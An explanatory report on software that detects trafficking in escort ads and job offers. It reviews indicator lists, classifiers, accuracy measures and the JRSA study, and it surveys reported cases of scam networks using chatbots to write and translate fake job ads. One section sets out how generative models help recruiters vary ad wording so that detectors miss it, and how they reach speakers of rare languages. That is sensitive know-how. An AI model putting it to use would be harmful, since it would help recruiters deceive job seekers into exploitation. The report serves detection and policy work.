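# Lessons from automated human-trafficking detection for policing AI-generated recruitment lures

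## What does trafficking-detection software look for?

Trafficking-detection software searches online advertisements for signs of human trafficking, which means recruiting, moving or holding a person by force, fraud, coercion or abuse of vulnerability to exploit them. Researchers, companies and police began building and using such software in the early 2010s. They used it mostly on escort ads, which offer sexual services for money, in large part because there were so many of them. *Combatting Human Trafficking in the Cyberspace* (Rodriguez Perez, 2023) gives a figure of about 150,000 a day, more than police have the staff to read.

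Traffickers also post false job offers to find victims, and some now write them with generative models, AI systems that produce new text, images, audio or video on request. People building software to detect these offers can draw on more than a decade of experience with escort ads. How much that experience helps depends on what a program can learn from each kind of ad, which in turn depends on what trafficking is.

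### Trafficking, sex work and bad jobs

Most governments work from the three-part definition of trafficking in the United Nations' *Protocol to Prevent, Suppress and Punish Trafficking in Persons* (2000). The act is recruiting, transporting, transferring, harbouring or receiving a person. The means can be force or threats, abduction, fraud, deception, the abuse of power or of someone's vulnerable position, or a payment to a person who controls the victim. The purpose is exploitation, which covers at least the exploitation of other people's prostitution, other sexual exploitation, forced labour, slavery, servitude and the removal of organs. Prosecutors need to show all three parts if the victim is an adult, but only the act and the purpose if the victim is under eighteen. The victim's consent to the exploitation is irrelevant if the trafficker has used any of the listed means.

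Purpose is a matter of intention, so prosecutors can bring a trafficking case before any forced labour has happened, provided the intention to exploit is clear. Skrivankova (2010) makes this point in *Between decent work and forced labour*, a paper for the Joseph Rowntree Foundation in Britain. A false job offer can therefore be part of a trafficking offence from the moment it draws somebody in.

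Sex work is selling sexual services without force, fraud or coercion. An adult who does this is not a trafficking victim under the Protocol, because nobody has used any of the means on them. Experts dispute this distinction, even within the United Nations. *Eliminating discrimination against sex workers and securing their human rights* (2023), by the UN Working Group on discrimination against women and girls, names the conflation of sex work with trafficking among the things that put sex workers at a disadvantage. Alsalem (2024), writing as the UN's Special Rapporteur on violence against women and girls in *Prostitution and violence against women and girls*, rejects the term "sex work" and describes prostitution as a system of violence in itself. The disagreement affects how to count a detector's mistakes. The Working Group considers it a harm when anti-trafficking measures infringe the rights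 of a consenting adult, while on Alsalem's view the woman in the ad is a victim however a program classifies her. A program meant to find trafficking as the Protocol defines it still has to distinguish it from sex work, since for adults the means are part of the offence.

Bad working conditions do not by themselves amount to forced labour. *Combating forced labour* (2025), a handbook from the International Labour Organization (ILO) and the International Organisation of Employers, still opens with the 1930 definition of forced labour as work that someone exacts under the menace of a penalty from a person who has not offered it voluntarily. Low pay does not meet that test. In the ILO's view, a worker's need to keep the job does not meet it on its own either. Skrivankova describes a continuum from decent work through minor and major breaches of labour law to forced labour, with most real cases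 somewhere in the middle. A yes-or-no answer fits those cases badly, which is a problem for a program that has to give one.

The usual signs of forced labour appear only after the worker has arrived. The ILO's list, which had six entries when Skrivankova wrote and has eleven now, includes seized passports, withheld wages, debt bondage and confinement to the workplace. A job ad is unlikely to mention any of these. But it can contain a false promise, and according to the ILO and IOE handbook, a worker has not accepted a job voluntarily if a recruiter lied to get them to take work they would otherwise have refused.

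### Ads that sell and ads that recruit

An escort ad is written after recruitment and is aimed at customers. Sex workers and traffickers want to make the same impression on those customers, so nobody can tell from the ad alone whether the person in it consents. Hundman, Kejriwal and colleagues, who built trafficking detectors for a US government programme over three years, report in *Always Lurking* (2017) that even a human reading the ad cannot confirm what the software concludes, and that only a real-world investigation can. Children are a partial exception, because consent is not at issue and the investigator instead needs to establish age, about which an ad may hold some clue.

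A recruitment lure is a false or deceptive job offer meant to draw its reader into exploitation. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime's *What Is Human Trafficking?* uses the term "fishing" for recruitment in which the trafficker posts a job ad and waits. In "hunting", the trafficker picks out a person, typically on social media, and pursues them. Software that reads public ads can detect only fishing. It also misses word-of-mouth recruitment through friends or relatives, which leaves no ad. A woman who answers a false job offer may later appear in an escort ad.

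Job offers are useful for detecting trafficking because they make claims that can be checked. They name an employer, a wage and a place, or noticeably leave these out. The International Trade Union Confederation's *The Role of the Internet in Trafficking for Labour Exploitation* describes Romanian agencies that advertised farm work in Spain and the Czech Republic and sent more than a hundred people there on contracts with foreign firms that did not exist. The recruits picked garlic and asparagus while the traffickers collected their pay, beat them and threatened them with a gun. In 2012 a Romanian court sent the agencies' administrators to prison. Checking a company register might have exposed the fake employers before anyone travelled, but escort ads can't be checked this way.

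Such a check has limits, as another case from the same research shows. A 45-year-old Romanian woman took a job as a live-in carer in Austria for a promised 1,490 euros a month. She had noticed that the German and Romanian versions of her contract differed, but the agency claimed online to be registered with the Austrian Chamber of Commerce, and she needed the work. The agent, who turned out to have no licence, took her passport and never paid her. Here too somebody could have checked the claim of registration, yet the prosecutor eventually closed the case because it was impossible to prove the agent's intent. Checking an offer can show deception, one of the means in the Protocol, but not purpose. An offer that passes every check may still come from a real employer who mistreats people.

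The most common false job offers may have nothing to do with trafficking. In a job scam, the fraudster wants the applicant's money or data, not their labour or body. But a job scam and a trafficking offer can start the same way. One victim in the trade unions' research, a welder identified as Mr C, found a job in Cyprus on a Romanian job site, paid the recruiting company 500 euros and signed a contract for 1,500 euros a month. When he landed, he lost his papers and contract, and the price for getting them back was 3,000 euros. He slept in a barrack with 70 other Romanians and worked in extremely hard conditions for a year and a half. If the recruiters had disappeared with the 500 euros, it would have been a job scam. An upfront fee is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't distinguish a scam from trafficking because traffickers charge fees too. In a related investigation, the estimated profit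 from contract fees was 179,549 euros from 60 workers.

The harm from confusing a scam with a trafficking lure depends on who acts on the warning. A job site that removes a false offer protects its users either way, but police who open a trafficking investigation into a scam lose time they needed for other work. This error is less serious than wrongly flagging an ad on an escort site, where the person who posted it may not have deceived anyone.

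### Counting signs and training classifiers

Before large language models arrived, developers had two main ways to pick out risky ads. The simpler one is to list indicators, features that people treat as warning signs, and have the program count them. In escort ads, investigators looked for unusually risky services, movement from city to city, and hints that the person was under age. For job offers, the trade unions' researchers searched websites and Facebook pages in several languages and listed unrealistic pay (such as 1,200 to 1,700 euros a month after tax for unskilled work in an Irish meat factory), administrative or finder's fees, a vague description of the work, no address for the recruiter, and a mobile number or general email address as the only contact. Anyone can see why the program flagged an ad, but the list includes only signs its writer already knew, and traffickers change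 their wording.

The second way is to train a classifier, a program that learns from labelled examples to sort new ads into classes such as risky and safe. A label is the answer that somebody has attached to an example. Hundman and colleagues went about it roughly as follows:

1. Crawlers, programs that copy web pages in bulk, collected ads and reviews from sites such as Craigslist and Backpage, a classified-ads site that US authorities have since closed.
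2. Other programs pulled out phone numbers, dates, places and images.
3. Police forces shared phone numbers and other identifiers from known or suspected trafficking cases, and the researchers labelled the matching ads as positive.
4. Experts could supply only a few ads that were definitely of no interest, so the team picked further groups of ads at random and labelled them negative, on the assumption that trafficking is rare.
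5. The program turned the words of each ad into numbers and learned which words went with which label.

The result was a risk score between 0 and 1 for a group of ads, not a single ad. The researchers had found that one ad often reveals little, but even a small set may show a pattern. A set is an ad cluster if shared text, images or contact details suggest that the ads come from one source.

The classifier learns only from steps 3 and 4, where the labels differ in quality. Ground truth is a label confirmed by a source outside the ad, such as an investigation or a court. A proxy label relies on a stand-in for the truth, such as a phone number shared with a suspected case. Ads that nobody has looked into and that researchers assume to be harmless also have proxy labels. Rodriguez Perez went further and used rules to generate the labels, so that, for instance, a linked group of ads could count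 as positive because it contained several phone numbers. A classifier trained that way mostly relearns the rules and so differs little from the rule-based method, though it may also pick up wording that tends to accompany them.

Four tools come up often in accounts of this work. Memex was a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency, to develop better search of particular parts of the web. DARPA's *Memex* counts efforts against trafficking among the programme's early successes, and Hundman and colleagues did their work under the programme. TellFinder, by the software company Uncharted, lets investigators search escort ads for identifying details that link the ads, according to *TellFinder and the Fight Against Human Trafficking* (Crouch, 2017), written on the company's behalf. Spotlight, from Thorn, an American non-profit that works against the sexual abuse of children, helps police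 look for minors in escort ads. Traffic Jam is a commercial search tool for investigators from Marinus Analytics, a company with its roots at Carnegie Mellon University.

### How to measure a detector

Suppose a site carries 1,000 ads, and investigators somehow establish that 20 are trafficking ads and 980 are harmless. A program flags 30 ads, of which 15 are trafficking ads and 15 are harmless.

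| Measure | What it answers | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | What share of all ads are trafficking ads? | 20 of 1,000, or 2% |
| Recall | What share of the trafficking ads did the program flag? | 15 of 20, or 75% |
| Precision | What share of the flagged ads are trafficking ads? | 15 of 30, or 50% |
| False positive rate | What share of the harmless ads did the program flag? | 15 of 980, or about 1.5% |

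The program misjudges only 1.5% of harmless ads, but a police officer working through its flags would find that half of them are wrong. Harmless ads outnumber trafficking ads by 49 to 1 here, so a small share of the harmless ads can equal a large share of the trafficking ads.

A false positive rate means little without knowing how prevalent trafficking is, and nobody has a good estimate of that. The International Organization for Migration acknowledges in *Trafficking in persons in the context of migration* that no reliable global or regional estimate exists. Rodriguez Perez cites a 2015 estimate by Dubrawski and colleagues that 5.5% of escort ads involve sex trafficking. That is a share of ads, and one victim may appear in many of them. It also doesn't apply to job offers, which come from a different mix of honest employers, scammers and traffickers.

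For job offers, precision also depends on what the flag means. If the 15 wrongly flagged ads in the example were all job scams, precision would be 50% for a flag meaning "trafficking" and 100% for one meaning "fraudulent offer".

Recall is the hardest of the four to measure accurately. The example assumed that investigators knew which of the 1,000 ads involved trafficking, including the 970 that the program did not flag. In practice, nobody investigates ads that no one has flagged, so researchers have to calculate recall from cases that the police already know about. If the program misses a form of trafficking that the police have never uncovered, its score does not fall.

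## What is known about AI-written job offers used by traffickers?

At least one criminal network has used a generative model to write fake job ads for a trafficking operation. Police and UN bodies believe the practice is more widespread and growing, but they give few examples and no figures. Investigators know much more about what happens to the people who answer such offers. Most of the recent evidence concerns scam compounds, guarded sites where traffickers force people to run online fraud.

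### From the post to the compound

A lure for a scam compound usually looks like an ordinary job ad on social media. Global Issues' *Forced online scams* (2026), a UN News article on a July alert from the International Organization for Migration (IOM), describes recruiters who look for people with good English and often a degree. In the Council of Europe's *Rising human trafficking for forced criminality*, Conny Rijken, president of its expert group on trafficking (GRETA), says recruiters also use job announcements, service advertisements and gaming sites.

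Once somebody replies, the recruiter often tries to move the conversation to an end-to-end encrypted messaging app, where only the people in the chat can read the messages. *New Frontiers* (2024) describes this move as typical of many kinds of trafficking. It is a policy brief by the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe and the support office of the Bali Process, a mainly Asia-Pacific forum on people smuggling and trafficking. Software that reads public ads can't follow the conversation into a private chat, and neither can researchers. *Investigating Human Trafficking Recruitment Online* (2024), a study done with an anti-trafficking organisation in an unnamed African country, covers only fake job ads because recruitment through invented friendships and romances takes place mostly in private chats.

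The recruiter then arranges the journey. IOM advises applicants to ask before they leave whether they will travel on a work permit, since a tourist visa is one warning sign of a trap. The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC) found in its 2026 global report on trafficking that some groups running compounds increasingly get their workers from specialised trafficking networks. Investigators have documented recruitment fees of 500 to 7,000 dollars per person, according to Global Issues' *Digital tools fuel a new era of human trafficking, UN report reveals* (2026). *Crime Justice Trends Quarterly* (2026), from the UN's crime research institute, UNICRI, also describes syndicates selling recruitment and trafficking services to one another. An investigator who traces an ad to its author may therefore find a recruiter who has never been to the compound.

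A paid ticket that looks generous can be the start of debt bondage, in which the trafficker claims that the victim owes money, for instance for the journey, and makes them work to pay it off. According to IOM, guards in the compounds take people's passports and phones, lock them in and watch them constantly. *Crime Trend Update* (2025), from the international police organisation INTERPOL, lists beatings, sexual exploitation, torture and rape alongside the debts. In early 2024, police in Namibia dismantled a scam centre whose operators had forced 88 young people to commit financial fraud, and seized 163 computers and 350 mobile phones.

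INTERPOL acknowledges that some people work in scam centres willingly, but the authorities do not always recognise those who work there unwillingly. Amy Pope, IOM's director general, said that the authorities identify many survivors as criminals. If a court records a trafficking victim as a fraudster, nobody labels the job ad that brought them there as a trafficking ad, so a classifier cannot learn from it.

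Other lures do not take victims abroad. In the Jamaica Gleaner's *Jamaicans urged to exercise extreme caution in responding to online employment opportunities* (2026), Troy Daure, a deputy superintendent of police, described a recent case in which a recruiter on a popular social media platform drew in a minor. The minor then brought in friends, believing that they would all be promoting a nightclub. Instead, they had to dance for the club until they were rescued. The friends may never have seen the recruiter's messages, so a program that detected the original contact could still have missed most of the victims.

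### Who can show that a model wrote the offer?

Proving that a model wrote a trafficker's job offer requires a record of the model producing it. AI developers have such records for their own products, while police are more likely to have access to victims, seized phones and copies of the ads. The published evidence can be sorted into three grades: confirmed cases, which rest on a record of the model's use; assessments, in which police or other experts say that traffickers use AI but don't document a case; and forecasts of what traffickers could do.

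The closest thing to a confirmed trafficking case comes from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reported that OpenAI had banned accounts belonging to scam centres in Cambodia after a tip from WhatsApp officials. The centres had used ChatGPT for investment, romance and gambling fraud, to impersonate law enforcement, and to create fake job ads aimed at people in India. OpenAI said some of the users had also used it to translate messages between staff and to document matters that appeared to concern recruitment, immigration status, working conditions and employee discipline.

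India is among the most common countries of origin for the victims of forced criminality in South-East Asia whom IOM has assisted, so the ads fit the known pattern. This is good evidence that a scam network had a chatbot write its job ads, but weaker evidence about what happened to any particular person. Bitdefender's *OpenAI shuts down ChatGPT accounts used by organized scam networks* notes that OpenAI cannot independently verify each case. More generally, an AI developer can see what its users typed but not what happened to the people who read the output.

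The other confirmed cases are job scams:

- Anthropic, the developer of the chatbot Claude, listed recruitment fraud campaigns among the misuse that Anthropic had found by spring 2025. In one, mainly aimed at Eastern Europe, the operators posed as hiring managers from real organisations. They gave Claude poorly written English and asked for the text as a native speaker would have written it, according to Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025).
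- In February 2025, OpenAI described accounts, apparently in Cambodia, that translated messages between Urdu and English for a fake, highly paid job. Victims had to pay in their own money before they could collect their supposed earnings, as OpenAI's *Task scam* (2025) explains.
- In June 2025 came OpenAI's *Operation "Wrong Number"* (2025), on accounts that also probably originated in Cambodia. They generated short messages in English, Spanish, Swahili, Kinyarwanda, German and Haitian Creole, offering high salaries for trivial tasks such as liking social media posts.

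These cases show that criminals use chatbots to write fake job offers, but not that they do it to traffic people. The two crimes may still be connected, because scam compounds use trafficked workers to run frauds. The person who asked a chatbot for a fake job offer may have been recruited through one. OpenAI did not establish this for either of the Cambodian cases.

INTERPOL's claim about job ads is a police assessment. In its June 2025 update, it wrote that criminals have "reportedly" used AI to generate convincing fake job ads that attract trafficking victims. The press release of 30 June, INTERPOL (2025), repeats the claim without "reportedly", which makes a second-hand report look like a finding. The documents also differ on where victims were taken. According to the update, about 74% of the destination countries were in South-East Asia, but according to the release, 74% of the victims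 went there. Neither document contains an example of an AI-written ad.

Criminal networks increasingly use AI and deepfakes (realistic fake images, audio or video) to recruit and manipulate victims, according to the news agency AFP's account of UNODC's new global report, published in The Straits Times as *Traffickers increasingly target girls online, UN report finds* (2026). The article gives no figure for this use of AI. It does report that girls made up 33% of detected victims of sexual exploitation in 2024, up from 23% in 2019, and that UNODC considers social media and messaging apps an important factor in the rise. UNODC and the European Union had already warned in July that criminal groups use "artificial intelligence-facilitated technologies" to expand their operations, according to CDE Almería's *UNODC and the EU warn of rising human trafficking for criminal activities* (2026).

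The third is a policy brief that GRETA published in September with the Baltic Sea states' task force against trafficking. According to the summary in the Council of Europe's announcement, *AI and human trafficking* (2026), criminals use AI to enhance all aspects of their activities, including recruitment, fake profiles and fraudulent documents. The brief draws on a 2025 conference and on material from international organisations, governments and academics. It is experts' interpretation of existing evidence, so it should not count as independent confirmation of what police and UN bodies had already said.

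The OSCE brief of November 2024 is mostly a forecast. It notes that there had been "very little research" into how traffickers use generative AI, and it sets out scenarios to help governments prepare. It also reports that people deceiving victims were already pasting in machine translations, and that some scammers in scam centres used AI in some contexts. Cases from OpenAI and Anthropic have since confirmed that chatbots are used to translate and polish job offers.

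### Has anyone measured the share?

Nobody appears to have measured what share of recruitment lures are AI-written. The figures in official statements count the countries victims come from. INTERPOL traced victims to 66 countries as of March 2025, while Pope spoke in July 2026 of victims from more than 80. The more than 3,500 people IOM assisted in South-East Asia between 2022 and 2025 came from 39 countries. These figures show how widely recruiters reach, whether or not they use AI. Because the figures come from different records, the difference between 66 and more than 80 does not measure growth, let alone growth due to AI.

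To calculate the share of trafficking lures written by AI, researchers would need a sample of known lures and a reliable way to tell which of them a model wrote. Known lures are hard to collect for the same reasons that ground truth is scarce in general. Identifying the AI-written ones is hard because traffickers can edit a model's text or use the model only to polish a human draft, as the Eastern European scammers did.

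Developers' records would not settle the matter, because each company sees only its own users. The OSCE brief pointed out in 2024 that anybody could download capable models for free and run them on a high-end laptop, where no company sees the requests. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that banned users increasingly appeared to be using several models. Developers also publish selected examples rather than rates. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), for instance, collects case studies of activity that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

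Traffickers did not need AI to recruit victims. INTERPOL has identified cases of trafficking for forced online fraud from as early as 2015. In March 2022, one of its operations uncovered 15 men and women whom recruiters had lured to a scam centre in Cambodia, and in June INTERPOL alerted police forces worldwide to the method. OpenAI did not release ChatGPT until that November. Fake offers of other kinds are also older than the chatbots. The African field study cites 539 social media pages promoting travel to Europe that UK authorities found in 2018. Recruiters could fill compounds with human-written ads, so even a high share of AI-written lures would not show that AI had caused the trafficking.

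In October 2025, OpenAI found that the criminals it had banned were adding AI to their existing ways of working instead of building new ones around it. One scam network, apparently in Cambodia, was trying to use AI to work more efficiently and without errors. OpenAI's *Scam operations* (2025) describes similar use by networks that probably originated in Cambodia, Myanmar and Nigeria, which wanted help with scripts, impersonation, translation and conversations with victims.

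### What a model changes for the trafficker

AI models can help traffickers with most steps before a victim departs, but the evidence is stronger for some steps than for others. For chat, the best evidence comes from romance scams, a related crime. In August 2025, Anthropic described a romance-scam bot that ran on AI models, as well as AI-powered services that supplied synthetic identities (Anthropic, 2025).

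| Task | What a model adds | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the ad | Fluent text in as many versions as the recruiter wants | Confirmed: job ads aimed at India (The Record) |
| Translating | Messages in languages that the recruiter does not speak | Confirmed for job scams (OpenAI) |
| Inventing a recruiter | A name, a history and a profile picture | Confirmed for fraud (OpenAI); assessment for trafficking (Council of Europe) |
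| Faking documents | Visas, certificates and identity papers | Assessment (Council of Europe) |
| Inventing an employer | A company website, with praise from people who do not exist | Forecast (OSCE) |
| Chatting after the first reply | Answers at any hour, for as long as it takes | Confirmed for romance scams (Anthropic); forecast for recruitment (OSCE) |

Using a language model to write job ads saves a trafficker little money by itself. Where a compound pays a recruiter hundreds or thousands of dollars per person, the wording of the ad can only have been a small part of the cost. But the model makes it easier to try again. A recruiter can write a different version for every town, replace an ad within minutes of its removal, and vary the wording enough that software may not recognise the versions as the work of one source. A language model does not help much with arranging the travel or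 holding the victim at the other end.

The change in language probably matters more. According to the OSCE brief, speakers of less common languages used to have some protection because few recruiters could write to them convincingly. The brief found that generative models often outperformed ordinary online translators in those languages, and that users could also ask for the right cultural context. It also predicted that recruiters would reach educated professionals more easily, since a model can supply the jargon of a trade. The June 2025 messages in Kinyarwanda and Haitian Creole support the point about less common languages, at least for job scams. Clumsy grammar also becomes a less useful warning sign.

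The OSCE brief argues that automated chat could let traffickers spend longer recruiting each victim. A human recruiter wants to get the victim to the place of exploitation quickly, because every week of conversation takes up working time. An automated conversation takes so little work that it could go on for months or years. The trafficker can also move the chat history from one model to another, which would leave each developer with only a fragment. Because the safety systems of commercial models tend to catch threats, the brief expected traffickers to use these models more for deceiving people than for threatening them. In 2024 it still considered a high level of technical skill necessary to build a program that searches social networks for victims by itself.

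AI may also affect whom the compounds want, and how many. The brief reported in 2024 that recruits' language skills had already become less critical because traffickers could rely on AI to communicate. In July 2026, however, IOM still described recruiters looking for good English speakers. The brief also raised the possibility that automated scams would reduce the demand for trafficked workers in the longer term. UNODC's figures run only to 2024, too early to test this, but they suggest demand was still growing until then. The number of adult men among detected victims in 2024 was 13% higher than in 2022 and 62% higher than in 2019, particularly in cases of forced labour and of other purposes such as online scams. In 2026, IOM still described the industry as rapidly expanding.

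### Domestic work

Evidence on the use of AI to recruit domestic workers is limited. Households in the Gulf states hire many cleaners, nannies and carers from East Africa and the Philippines, often through agents, and some of these workers end up in forced labour. But none of the confirmed cases of AI-written job offers described above is known to involve domestic workers, and INTERPOL's update covers only scam centres.

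A few findings bear on the question indirectly. The messages in Swahili and Kinyarwanda show that fraudsters already generate job offers in East African languages. Ethiopia and Kenya are among the main home countries of the people IOM has helped after they left scam compounds in South-East Asia, so recruiters for one kind of exploitation are already reaching job seekers in both countries. The African field study examined fraudulent job offers on social media in a single country, including how traffickers recruit, how investigators respond and what the offers look like. It did not set out to determine whether a person or an AI had written them.

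The lack of known cases may reflect who is looking for them more than how recruiters behave. A scam centre that runs many accounts and several frauds at once gives an AI developer many signs to detect. A dishonest agent who asks for a Swahili ad for a live-in housekeeper in Riyadh is making a request that honest agencies also make. The job may exist, and the agent may be lying only about the wage, the hours or the freedom to leave.

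The trade unions' research describes a Romanian carer who went to Austria although the German and Romanian versions of her contract differed. Today a recruiter could use a chatbot to produce two matching versions in a minute, so the next applicant would not have even that reason to hesitate.

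## Do the warning signs in an ad point to trafficking?

A few warning signs in escort ads are associated with trafficking, but most of those that police have relied on are not, and some appear more often in the ads of independent sex workers. The best evidence comes from a US study that compared ads from trafficking cases with ads from cases whose files showed no trafficking. Nobody seems to have run a comparable test on job ads, where recruiters can now use generative models to remove some of the signs that investigators look for.

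### The list decides how many ads look suspicious

Researchers found at least one trafficking indicator in 82% of 1,436 escort ads on Backpage's Hawaii pages. Their seven indicators included a mention of the person's nationality or ethnicity, frequent moves from place to place, and an offer to receive customers but not to visit them. A sex worker who toured the islands and saw customers only in her own hotel room would have matched two of them.

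Giommoni and Ikwu (2021), in *Identifying human trafficking indicators in the UK online sex market*, studied a larger set of ads. They copied every profile that was active on Britain's largest site for sex workers in the first week of February 2020, and kept the 17,362 in which women offered to meet male clients in person. Of these ads, 58.3% had exactly one of ten indicators, 21.3% had two, 1.7% had three or more, and 19% had none. Police would have about 14,100 ads to look into if one indicator were enough for suspicion, but about 300 if it took three. Neither the Hawaiian nor the British researchers knew which ads involved trafficking, so their percentages depend on the indicators they chose as much as on the ads.

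Many of these lists go back to one that UNODC compiled from expert opinion. It describes someone an officer or a social worker might meet, who shows fear, has little contact with their family or feels unable to leave. An ad reveals almost none of this. Giommoni and Ikwu started with 59 indicators and could turn only eight into something a program can find in an ad, then added two from earlier research on minors. Three of their ten indicators measure control by another person. One is the use of "we", "she" or "they" in the text, and another is a phone number that appears in more than one ad. Two friends who share a phone and work together for safety could match both indicators.

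Giommoni and Ikwu found that earlier researchers had often chosen indicators based on little more than assumption. One team had counted a link to another website as a sign of trafficking because it suggested a more elaborate organisation. Another had counted poor English without saying how poor it had to be, so nobody else could repeat the count. The US National Institute of Justice makes a similar criticism of American police work. It says investigators passed signs on to one another, later studies cited the UN's list as definitive, and nobody checked whether the signs were less common in ads unrelated to trafficking.

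An untested list of indicators can also appear to confirm itself. De Vries and Cockbain (2024), in *Governing through Indicators*, report that until recently, the forms British officials used to refer suspected victims included indicator checklists. If officials recognise victims partly by the indicators, the recognised victims will tend to show them. De Vries and Cockbain also argue that the usual lists favour one kind of victim, a young white woman forced into sex work with extreme violence. A man packing meat for half his promised wage would fit such lists less well.

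It also matters who chooses the warning signs. A British tool called the Sex Trafficking Identification Matrix drew on interviews with 26 experts but no sex workers, according to *Sex Workers As Collateral Damage, Once Again*, a critique by the sex workers' group SWARM. Sex workers could have pointed out which of the supposed signs are ordinary features of their own ads.

### Testing the signs against closed cases

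For *Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich, 2022), the Justice Research and Statistics Association (JRSA), an American research organisation, consulted trafficking survivors, sex workers, police, prosecutors and victim advocates, both before collecting the data and after analysing it. The team drew up 27 possible indicators from these discussions and earlier research.

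To determine which ads involved trafficking, the researchers read closed police and prosecution files from California, Georgia, Texas and Nebraska. They judged whether the facts met the federal definition of sex trafficking, regardless of the charge. This matters because prosecutors often accept convictions on lesser charges. In one case, police arrested a man for trafficking but he pleaded guilty to promoting prostitution, so a study based on convictions would have misclassified his ads. If a file had too little detail, the researchers recorded the outcome as unknown. They then used phone numbers from the files to retrieve missing ads from archives such as TellFinder. For three more states, they took massage ads from an existing dataset whose compiler had checked the outcomes with prosecutors.

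The final sample had 1,586 ads from 318 cases. Of these, 79% belonged to trafficking cases and 9% to cases without trafficking, while the outcome was unknown for 12%. The main analysis excluded massage ads, ads with unknown outcomes, and incomplete records, which left 853 ads from 75 cases. It estimated how each sign changed the odds of trafficking (the chance that an ad involves trafficking divided by the chance that it does not), with the other signs held constant.

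| Sign in the ad | Odds of trafficking, compared with ads that lack the sign |
|---|---|
| Hidden phone number (digits spelled out, or emojis or spaces between them) | 12.7 times as high |
| Ethnicity of the person advertised | 6.5 times as high |
| Words that suggest youth | 5.8 times as high |
| Words of reassurance, such as "100% real" | 5.7 times as high |
| Words about travel, such as "new in town" | 0.29 times as high (71% lower) |
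| Available at all hours | 0.08 times as high (92% lower) |
| Stated age under 23, prices, screening of clients, several people in one ad | No reliable difference |

The report describes the result for hidden numbers as an increase of almost 12 times, but the chance that an ad with a hidden number involves trafficking also depends on how common trafficking is. Suppose an ad with an ordinary phone number has a 5.5% chance of involving trafficking, which is the 2015 estimate for escort ads. If the ratio held across the whole market, a hidden number would raise that chance to about 42%. An officer who followed up ads with hidden numbers would find trafficking far more often than one who picked ads at random, but most of the ads would still not involve it.

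Judging by the standard error, the data are compatible with a ratio anywhere from about 2 to about 79. One reason for this wide range is that only 108 of the non-massage ads definitely did not involve trafficking. Another is that ads from the same case resemble each other, so 853 ads provide less information than 853 unrelated ads would.

Most trafficking ads lack a hidden number, the strongest sign in the study. It appeared in about 14% of the full sample. Among ads for which the researchers knew the person's real age, it appeared in 24% of those for adults but only 11% of those for children, so it is less useful for identifying children, the victims police most want to find.

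### Signs that failed or pointed the other way

Police had long read "new in town" or "leaving soon" as evidence that a trafficker was moving a victim around. The sex workers consulted for the study also travel, and they use such phrases to attract customers. The evidence against the police reading was even stronger for availability at all hours, which investigators had taken as a sign of quotas. The study's booklet for police, *Law Enforcement Guide on Indicators of Sex Trafficking in Online Escort Ads* (Lugo-Graulich and Meyer, 2021), misreports this result. It states that ads offering availability at all hours are 10% less likely to involve trafficking, but in the regression, the odds were more than 90% lower.

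The age stated in an ad did not help identify trafficking. Trafficking victims were on average 2.7 years younger than their ads claimed, while sex workers in the cases without trafficking were slightly older than theirs claimed. The average stated age was 24.0 in the ads for victims and 22.0 in the others, so an officer who looked for the lowest stated ages would have tended to pick ads from the cases without trafficking.

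The investigators whom the team interviewed said that they first looked for photos of someone who seemed young. In the sample, such photos were three to four times as common in ads without trafficking, or with an unknown outcome, as in trafficking ads. The National Institute of Justice's *Unconventional Wisdom* (2024) highlights this result, but it is weaker than it sounds because only 19 of the ads known to be free of trafficking had usable photos, and the person looked young in five of them. A firmer finding is that the person looked young in only 9% of the 507 trafficking ads with photos, so a search that starts with this sign will miss most trafficking ads. Photos can also mislead. Filters can make an adult look younger or a child look older, and in one case two trafficked girls told police that the photos in their ads were not of them.

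The survivors in the discussion groups expected to be able to tell from a photo when somebody did not want to be there. They may be right, but the researchers could not test this because only four ads showed a person who looked unwilling, and all four came from one case whose outcome was unknown.

Among ads with emojis, the emojis that stand for sexual services appeared in 57% of trafficking ads and 18% of non-trafficking ads. The guide describes this considerable gap as "slightly more" and concludes that emojis were not useful either. However, these emojis were most common, at 70%, in ads whose outcome nobody could determine, so their value as a sign depends on how many of those ads were trafficking. The researchers were right not to recommend them, but they did not show that emojis are worthless as a sign.

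Warning signs did not carry over well even from one kind of sex ad to another. In the massage ads, hidden phone numbers and mentions of ethnicity did not reliably distinguish trafficking ads from other ads. Prices did not do so in the other escort ads, but they appeared in 54% of the massage ads that involved trafficking and 8% of those that did not. Words of reassurance were the only sign that made a reliable difference in both groups. These results are a reason for caution about applying indicators from escort ads to job ads.

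### What police had already filtered out

The JRSA team warned that its sample was biased because the ads came from police, who had used some of the same indicators to decide which ads to investigate. A trafficking ad without youthful language was less likely to be investigated, and so less likely to enter the sample. This could make youthful language seem more typical of trafficking than it is, and the researchers advise using that indicator with caution. The harmless ads also came from cases in which somebody had suspected a crime, so they may differ from the ads of the many sex workers whom police never investigate.

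The ads are also old, mostly from before US authorities closed Backpage in 2018, and 57% of them had appeared there. The researchers recommend repeating the study with a larger dataset. Even so, the study had known case outcomes and a basis for comparison, which the earlier lists lacked.

### Can an ad ever be enough?

In 2024, Giommoni went further than he had with Ikwu, arguing that ads alone can never identify trafficking because exploiters and independent workers want the same customers. Both have a reason to use any phrase that brings in business, and whichever starts later can copy the other's ad.

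In one of the JRSA cases, for example, a gang had taken two girls from New York to Georgia, and ads linked to the case promised that the person was "100% independent". This was the most direct statement about consent, and it was false, but a truly independent worker would also choose those words.

The JRSA results do not fit the strongest version of the argument, however. If ads were written only with customers in mind, none of the signs should have separated the two groups, but six did, four pointing towards trafficking and two away from it. The best of the six, a hidden phone number, does not help customers, who have to work out the digits, but it makes sense as a defence against police and their search programs. An exploiter who faces a long sentence has more reason to hide the number than a sex worker who risks a fine, though in most of the United States she has reason to hide it too.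 Ads seem to differ least in what the writer wants customers to see, and may differ in what the writer wants to keep from the police.

The argument applies less fully to two kinds of ad. One is an ad for a child, where the question is age and not consent. Investigators still have to find the child first, and neither the stated age nor the photo is a reliable guide. The other is an ad with a phone number or name already linked to a known case. The evidence of trafficking is then in the case file, and the ad only shows where to look. The three JRSA cases that the report describes in detail came to light through an interview with a woman in jail, a relative's call about a missing girl, and a tip from hotel staff, not through ads. Ads helped investigators once they knew whom they were looking for.

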